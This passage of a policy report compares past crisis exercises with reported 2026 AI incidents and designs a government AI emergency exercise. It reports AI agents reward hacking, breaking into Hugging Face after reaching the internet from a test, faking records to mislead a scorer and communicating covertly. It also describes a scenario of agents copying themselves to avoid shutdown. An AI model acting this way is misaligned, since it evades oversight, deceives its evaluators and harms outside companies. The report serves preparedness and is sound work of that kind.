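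The exercises deserve only modest credit for foreseeing the dependence, because a written study without players had described it a year earlier. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reported that detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, and that nobody had set clear thresholds for an emergency response. Two of its authors later helped write the report on the European sessions, so at least some of the people behind those sessions already knew about both problems.

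The European scenario was also wrong about what the developer would know. Its officials worried that the developer would give them a biased account of its model's risks, but in July 2026 OpenAI did not know what its own agents had done. If a minister had phoned the company on 17 July, it would probably have said, in good faith, that it was only a worried customer. Robot Insurgency's players came closer, because they realised that the government would also need information from the owners of affected networks.

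### An ordinary motive inside a safety test

None of the four published scenarios is known to have started in a safety test. In *AI & CYBER* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, human opportunists and then a state-sponsored attacker target companies and their AI systems. In the European sessions, criminals misuse a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise in Washington is the closest match to the 2026 incidents. Its designers correctly anticipated that trouble could start inside a developer, but they also included foreign interference.

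Robot Insurgency left the agents' motives unknown, and the players wanted to better understand a rogue AI's psychology. At OpenAI, investigators could learn much about the motive by reading the agents' written reasoning. Officials in a similar crisis would therefore need access to the developer's records more urgently than a general theory of AI motives.

The motive was also foreseeable. AI researchers have studied "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, for at least a decade. Exercise designers could have asked what a much more capable agent would do to pass a test it could not solve.

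Anthropic has found four more incidents, all during cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it. If half of all serious incidents began in testing, the probability that all six of these did would be 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. But Anthropic's four incidents had a common cause, and counting them as one event leaves three and raises the probability to 12.5%. Developers can also search their test records more easily than anyone can search what agents do elsewhere. Testing is clearly one place where incidents start, but it may not be the main one.

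The incidents also show that it is hard to measure danger by where it appears. After two tabletop exercises showed that policymakers knew little about loss of control, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposed a warning scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes cases with at least three different signs, concealment and measurable harm. The Hugging Face break-in has features of both, since it began in a controlled test but harmed an outside company. The agents also faked parts of their records in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, although all the fakes were small and mainly meant to mislead the scorer.

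### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The White House situation room became involved in the aviation failure, according to a headline in Fortune. The Associated Press reported that the outages drew attention to AI, but that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

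This resembles the opening of Robot Insurgency, where many systems fail at about the same time and officials have to decide who is responsible. But the exercise's players knew they were facing an attack, while officials in November first had to work out whether there had been one. RAND's 1995 cyber exercise had prepared players better for this question, since they realised that officials might not be able to tell an attack from an accident.

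A cluster of failures can easily be a coincidence. Suppose outages this serious happen independently, at an average rate of one a week. The chance of five or more in a given week is about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. When such a week happens, people notice it and start looking for a single cause.

Organisations have been hurrying to repair security flaws that AI has found, and hasty repairs can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the National Security Agency's outage, but Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. None of the four exercises is known to have included a crisis in which AI leads people to damage their own systems by trying to protect them.

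Players in Robot Insurgency said they would favour more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones, if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. If officials had reacted this way in November, they might have shut down working systems because of unrelated faults. But early reassurance can also be wrong. When OpenAI's internal service crashed on 4 July, the staff who responded found and repaired a security compromise but missed the communication between agents that helped make the later attack possible.

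### Small incidents and severe scenarios

Two incidents are a small sample, and neither became a national crisis. OpenAI's agents obtained some private data and forced two companies to rebuild parts of their systems, but nobody died. The testers had removed safeguards that normally apply to customers. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Incidents that begin with ordinary customers could therefore look quite different.

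Exercise designers can reasonably reply that they were preparing for something else. Smith and colleagues chose loss of control because it could be so severe. They set their scenario in late 2025 or early 2026, and no such attack happened then, but they had not offered it as a forecast. Companies can handle small incidents without a cabinet meeting, so a government has more reason to rehearse the rare incident that a company cannot handle, just as it may prepare for a national blackout that has never happened.

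This is a good defence of the scenarios' scale, which the July incidents can't refute, but a weaker defence of where they begin. A severe loss of control might also start with an unexplained alarm in a company's test, and the people on duty would have the best chance to stop it. At OpenAI, the decision to let the test continue came on 27 June, almost two weeks before the main attack began. Robot Insurgency starts after 26 people have already died, so its players don't practise deciding whether to let a test continue.

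## Design features that went with usefulness, and an AI exercise that uses them

An AI exercise could correct one weakness of Robot Insurgency by starting earlier, with an alarm that staff at an AI company can't explain. Older exercises also differed in who played, whether anyone carried out real tasks and what happened to the findings. Their record gives some idea of which differences matter.

### Ten exercises compared

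In the table, "varied" means players faced clearly different crises, and "free" means their choices changed what happened next. "Leaders" are the people who would make the main decisions in a real crisis, and "staff" are those who would carry them out. An exercise was "recent" if the event it is compared with came within six months. "Live" means people performed some real tasks, "owners" means someone was responsible for each finding, and "public" means the organisers chose to publish the findings. A question mark means there is no clear public record, and a dash means no comparable event followed.

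| Exercise | Varied | Free | Leaders | Staff | Repeated | Recent | Live | Owners | Public | Retest | Usefulness shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, 1962–67 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No | No | Prediction |
| Eligible Receiver, 1997 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | ? | No | ? | Gaps, persuasion |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | No | No | Partly | No | No | – | No | No | Yes | No | Persuasion |
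| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | – | Yes | ? | No | No | A gap the sponsor set aside |
| Alice, 2016 | No | ? | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | Anticipation, gaps |
| Cygnus, 2016 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Gaps, a draft law |
| Elsa and Socrates, 2017 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Partly | Practice, gaps |
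| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | ? | No | No | Gaps |
| South Korea, 2019 | No | ? | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | ? | No | Anticipation, practice |
| Eilat hospital, 2023 | No | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Practice, gaps (in drills only) |

All the exercises with live tasks found gaps, and some also gave useful practice. SIGMA is the clearest example of an exercise that combined free play with prediction. Dark Winter persuaded leaders even though it had almost none of these design features, so an exercise's influence is a poor sign of good design.

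These associations don't prove that the design features made the exercises useful. There are only ten cases, and most are well known because something happened afterwards. Many hospitals have held exercises like Socrates without an attack following, and nobody knows whether those exercises would have helped.

It is also easy to find a false pattern in so few cases. Suppose that five of ten exercises were useful and that a feature with no effect was present in five of the ten. The feature would appear in at least four of the five useful exercises about 10% of the time by chance alone (26/252). With ten such features, all independent, the chance that at least one would appear that often in the useful exercises is about 66%. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that large health emergencies are too rare for statistics to be of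 much use in identifying what predicts a good response.

### What evaluators have measured

Research on exercise design does little to fill this gap. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found only 15 relevant studies, ten of which described a single exercise. Six of the 15 reported enough detail to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The studies recommend having one main aim, training the facilitators, matching players to the decisions and asking specific questions with a time limit. This is sensible advice from experienced organisers, but hardly anyone has tested it by comparing exercises with and without these features.

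Evaluators also tend to stop measuring when the exercise ends. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies. Ten measured participants' reactions and ten measured learning, but only two measured later behaviour and three measured results.

Participants' approval of an exercise is a poor guide to whether officials will act on its lessons. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* (Thornton, Iannotti and colleagues, 2021) reports that 70% to 90% of participants agreed that Cygnus had achieved its aim. They may have been right, since the aim was to assess Britain's preparedness, but officials did not finish implementing most of the lessons.

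The largest comparison of tabletop exercises is in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007). It covers 31 exercises that the three researchers helped to run with American health departments between 2003 and 2006, on smallpox, influenza, plague, anthrax, botulism and invented diseases. Nearly all the departments had the same problems, whatever the disease. For example, their plans for extra hospital capacity were too vague to use (one participant said they had tents and beds but no staff for them), and they were unsure when to hand control to the state.

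*Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* (Chugh, Akande and colleagues, 2024) describes a World Health Organization exercise that produced a similar result in four countries. The Cook Islands' scenario was a cat influenza that had spread to people, and Mongolia's was an outbreak of avian influenza at a lake near its capital. In all four countries, players found it unclear who led or who did what. But the organisers had made coordination one of the main topics, so they were likely to find problems with it. If changing the disease has so little effect on the findings, organisers who want varied scenarios should change who has to act and what they can do.

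### Which features have the best evidence

The best-designed evidence is for free play, because Green's experiments compared role-playing by opposing parties directly with other forecasting methods. However, those experiments only show that role-playing helps people predict decisions, mostly in commercial and labour disputes.

The next feature is live tasks, which matter more to a government that wants to respond better. The Manchester responders credited the real-time exercise far more often than the tabletop, though Skryabina and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to differences in people's jobs. The exercise in Gothenburg revealed problems that earlier tabletops had missed. Operational staff took part in every exercise with live tasks, so the record doesn't show how much each of the two features contributed.

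There is moderate evidence for repetition, since both Green and RAND learned more from several runs than they would have from one.

The evidence for giving each action an owner comes mainly from failures. Nobody was responsible for the actions from Alice, and several lapsed. Dausey and colleagues often saw health departments rediscover gaps that earlier exercises or real emergencies had exposed, because the departments had lacked the time or knowledge to fix them. Naming an owner is probably necessary but not sufficient, since some lessons from Cygnus were assigned to a named department and still stalled. There is one encouraging example of retesting, the hospital in Eilat, but it had no comparison hospital.

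Holding an exercise shortly before an emergency plausibly helps because people forget, but the evidence comes from responders in Manchester and South Korea who happened to have exercised recently. The case for using real decision-makers as players is mixed. They are probably better than students at showing what a government would do in a nuclear crisis, but McGeorge Bundy played in SIGMA and still dismissed its results.

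The evidence is weakest for publishing findings and varying scenarios. British councils said they would have planned differently if they had seen the findings on quarantine, which is plausible but untested. Governments have made such planning difficult by withholding findings. According to Thornton and colleagues, the public first saw the draft report on Crimson Contagion when the New York Times published it in March 2020, and British ministers said in June 2020 that releasing the Cygnus findings was "not in the national interest". None of the ten exercises used varied scenarios. The argument for them is that Britain rehearsed a small coronavirus outbreak and a large influenza pandemic but never a large outbreak of a new disease.

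### A decision and three scenarios

The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) tells British planners to begin with a "master question", the problem the exercise is meant to solve. For a national government drafting an AI law, the question could be whether a named official should be able to order a company to suspend an AI system for 72 hours before anyone has proved harm.

The government should write down before the exercise which results would change its mind. For example, if companies stop their systems voluntarily within an hour in every run, the power may be unnecessary. If officials can't find out whose system is responsible, the power is useless without a duty to report incidents.

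The organisers then write three scenarios in which the order would have different effects.

| | Misuse | Accident in testing | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What players see first | Hospitals in two regions lose their appointment records | A software company reports an intruder it can't identify | A cloud company finds AI agents on accounts that nobody admits to owning |
| Hidden cause | Criminals are using a model they downloaded | Agents in a developer's security test have reached the internet | Agents have copied themselves to avoid being shut down |
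| Opposing players | The criminals | The developer's managers, who fear a lawsuit | The agents, and a foreign government that hosts some of the copies |
| Would the order help? | No, because nobody can recall the model | Yes, if officials find the developer in time | Partly, because some copies are abroad |

The last two scenarios may need different responses. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidental loss of control, which comes from how systems interact, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents he recommends "circuit-breakers", automatic cut-offs that are quick to reset, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For an adversarial system he recommends planned escalation, from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks and, at worst, the power supply.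 Officials would also have to remove the system before restoring service, because it might have left dormant copies that could restart.

Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out how to detect an incident and verify what kind it is, but officials would need to do both before choosing between his two responses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't clearly fit either category, and their motive was unclear for weeks. The organisers should therefore not tell players which of the three scenarios they are in.

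### Predictions and free play

Before play starts, each player privately predicts what the group will decide and which steps will fail, and gives a probability for each prediction. A few outside experts who have read the scenarios do the same. The organisers can score these predictions with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a single yes-or-no event, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). If officials fail to reach the developer's duty engineer within 30 minutes, someone who was 90% sure they would succeed scores 0.81, and someone who was 60% sure scores 0.36.

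The predictions also show what the exercise added. If nearly everyone expected the duty engineer to be unreachable, a short questionnaire would have found the problem with less effort. A failure that nobody predicted is better evidence that the exercise was worth holding.

Four groups of about 12 people play all three scenarios in half-day sessions. The order varies between groups because players learn and get tired as they go. One group should include the minister and officials who would hold the new power, and the others can use their deputies. Companies should play themselves. Junior officials may be reluctant to admit mistakes in front of a minister, so they could play in a separate room and join the minister for the debrief. Dausey and colleagues brought some participants in at different stages, but participants complained that they learned less from one another as a result.

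The facilitator asks for specific decisions, such as "Do you order the company to suspend the system? You have 15 minutes." Dausey and colleagues recommend forcing decisions because open discussion can end without any. The options should always include "wait", because wargames give players a strong bias towards action, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. The organisers can measure this bias by changing two of the four runs of the third scenario so that the mysterious accounts belong to a forgotten but harmless research project. If players shut down networks just as readily in those runs, the new law needs a higher standard of evidence.

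Three umpires rule separately on the results of important moves and record their reasons before comparing them. If a ruling would end the game early, they record it as a result and only then restart play, as the controllers of Millennium Challenge should have done. The facilitator can clarify the rules but shouldn't suggest solutions, because that would hide the gaps the exercise is meant to find.

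### Testing the contacts and the shutdown

Participants in the discussions will make many promises, such as that the developer can stop a model within minutes. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set out clear escalation procedures and train in them regularly. A functional exercise a few weeks later can test whether these procedures connect with the government's.

The organisers agree on a two-week period with the companies but keep the exact time secret. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a government duty officer calls the developer's emergency number and asks it to suspend a harmless copy of a model, which the developer has set up on isolated machines for this purpose. Evaluators record how long it takes to:

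- reach a person with the authority to act
- prove that the call really comes from the government
- suspend the copy and save its records
- confirm that no other copy is running

The last task may be the hardest, because OpenAI missed a running version when it first shut down its research models. The organisers should hide a second harmless copy in a different account to see whether anyone finds it. They also need a code word that stops the exercise immediately, and they must keep the test away from customers' systems.

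Evaluators should also check whether several agencies have listed the same experts to call on. Health departments in Dausey and colleagues' exercises found that they might have counted the same nurses and security officers several times, because some worked for more than one institution. Few people can examine an unfamiliar AI model, so several agencies may be relying on the same people.

A test of this kind can be useful even if the plan works perfectly, so the Cabinet Office is too strict here when it says that such an exercise was probably a wasted opportunity. If officials reach the right engineer in ten minutes on a Sunday night, the government has learned something it needs to know for the law.

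### Actions and a retest

Each finding then needs an owner, a deadline, money and a test that would show the work is finished. The UK government's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* distinguishes identified lessons from implemented ones, which must produce measurable changes in behaviour. In its example, staff have six weeks to correct a procedure for approving public statements. They practise the new version in a small tabletop exercise, and the organisation tests it again in its annual programme.

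An action from an AI exercise could be just as precise. The head of the government's AI duty team might have six weeks to obtain two emergency contacts from every major developer, and would finish the task only when staff had reached all of them on three unannounced calls. Dausey and colleagues eventually asked each health department to draft plans for no more than three priorities, which helps keep important work from getting lost in a long list. The government should publish the findings and deadlines within three months, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

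After six months, the organisers repeat the live tasks with a changed scenario and different staff. Skryabina and colleagues found that the Manchester response relied too heavily on experienced people who had recently done an exercise, so a retest with the same staff could hide a weakness. Adding a comparison group would make the results more convincing than those Katz-Dana and colleagues obtained in Eilat. For example, the government could introduce a new procedure with one developer, delay it with another and retest both. If both improve equally, the first test probably helped more than the procedure did.

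### The chance that a gap is found and fixed

If one run of an exercise has a 30% chance of revealing a particular gap, four independent runs have about a 76% chance of revealing it at least once (1 − 0.7^4). But if officials act on only eight of every 22 findings, as they did after Cygnus, the chance that they find and fix the gap is about 28% (0.76 × 8/22).

Four more runs would raise this only to about 34%, while completing 16 of the 22 findings, with no extra runs, would raise it to about 55%. The first few runs are still worthwhile. With these numbers, the fourth run adds 3.7 percentage points, while completing one more finding after three runs adds 3.0. After four runs, completing one more finding adds 3.5 points, compared with 2.6 for a fifth run.

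That comparison assumes that one run of the exercise costs the same as carrying out one finding. Updating a phone list costs much less than a run, while hiring a team that can examine AI models costs much more. It also assumes that every finding is equally likely to be carried out. After Cygnus, the hardest and most important tasks were among those that stalled, so the chance of fixing a serious gap may be lower than 28%.

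Runs are rarely independent either. RAND gave its four Robot Insurgency groups the same scenario, so an assumption that hid a gap from one group could hide it from all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the scenario hides the gap completely, for instance because it supplies a working contact at the developer, and that otherwise each run has a 60% chance of revealing the gap. A single run still has a 30% chance overall, but four runs now have only a 49% chance, and adding more runs can't raise the chance above 50%.

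Using two scenarios by independent writers, with two runs each, would raise the chance from 49% to about 66%. Organisers who can afford only four runs should therefore pay for a second writer before a fifth run. The writers need to come from different backgrounds, because two AI safety researchers who have read the same reports may make the same assumptions.

### Where AI differs from the older fields

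AI scenarios go out of date faster than pandemic ones. One of the Ottawa scenarios for 2030 was out of date by late 2026. Designers should date every assumption about what AI can do and check them all again just before play. Findings about legal powers and emergency contacts will last longer than findings about which defences an agent can defeat.

Private companies also control most of the information. Officials can count hospital beds when they plan for a pandemic, but they can't easily find out how many copies of an AI model are running or what its developer's monitoring has missed. Companies may keep even serious preparations secret, as with the rehearsals that Curi reported. Before the exercise, the government and the companies should agree in writing on which records evaluators can see and who can remove information from the report. If a company refuses, its refusal is evidence about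 how much the government could learn in a real crisis.

There is also very little history to check an umpire's rulings against. Umpires can draw on a few incidents from 2026, but nothing on the scale of a national emergency. For any important result, such as how fast agents spread, they should give a range, pick a value from it at random, and continue the game with that value. If the players' decision depends on which value is picked, the government knows to research that result next.

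People also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Lawson, for example, rejects the AI executives' forecasts of an imminent catastrophe. Pandemic planners, by contrast, argue about how deadly the next virus will be, but few doubt there will be one. Organisers should record each player's views on AI before play and put both sceptics and worried players in each group. They can then give priority to measures that both sides support, such as a tested emergency contact.

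### Other ways to spend the money

An exercise competes for money and staff with other ways of preparing.

| Method | What it does best | Main weakness | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Estimates how likely an event is | Gives nobody practice | Deciding which dangers to prepare for |
| Incident review | Finds causes in real records | Covers only what has already happened | After a serious incident or near miss |
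| Tabletop exercise | Reveals disagreements about authority and plans | People can promise things they can't do | When no plan exists |
| Live drill | Shows whether people can do a task, and how fast | Covers only a few tasks | When a procedure exists |

Forecasts take little effort to make, and anyone can check their accuracy later. But AI has few close precedents, so forecasts based on analogies may work less well than they did for Green and Armstrong. Forecasting an incident, even perfectly, also doesn't test whether the emergency number is correct.

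Incident reviews have an advantage over exercises because nobody has to invent the events. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* describes how soldiers, air crews, firefighters and chemical workers compare what was supposed to happen with what did, and ask why they differed. According to *"A debriefer must be neutral" and other debriefing myths*, a meta-analysis found that debriefs designed for learning improved performance by 20% to 25% on average. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of the research for child welfare agencies, reports that reviews work better with objective records such as video. It also notes that most of the rigorous studies come from training. AI developers often have unusually complete records of what their agents did. A government that can obtain those records should probably review the incidents of 2026 before commissioning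 an exercise scenario.

Plans and policies are a weaker substitute for any of these methods. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* (Goniewicz, van der Wal and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents on European health security and found policies and formal mechanisms more often than completed exercises or use in real events. It also cites a study of 177 countries in which pandemic preparedness scores had no meaningful association with COVID-19 infection or fatality rates.

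For a fixed budget, a mix of activities is likely to be better than more tabletop runs. A government might be able to afford either four tabletop runs or one tabletop run, one live drill and someone to pursue the findings. Four runs with follow-up at the Cygnus rate give a 28% chance of finding and fixing a gap, as before. If the drill has a 60% chance of revealing the gap and the extra person doubles the number of completed findings from 8 to 16 of 22, the mix gives a chance of (1 − 0.7 × 0.4) × 16/22, or about 52%.

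Nobody has measured how much better a drill is at revealing gaps, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The mixture would still give about 37% if the drill were no better than a tabletop run, but only about 26%, slightly worse than the four runs, if the extra person achieved nothing. A government should therefore secure the staff and authority to carry out the findings before it schedules the exercise.
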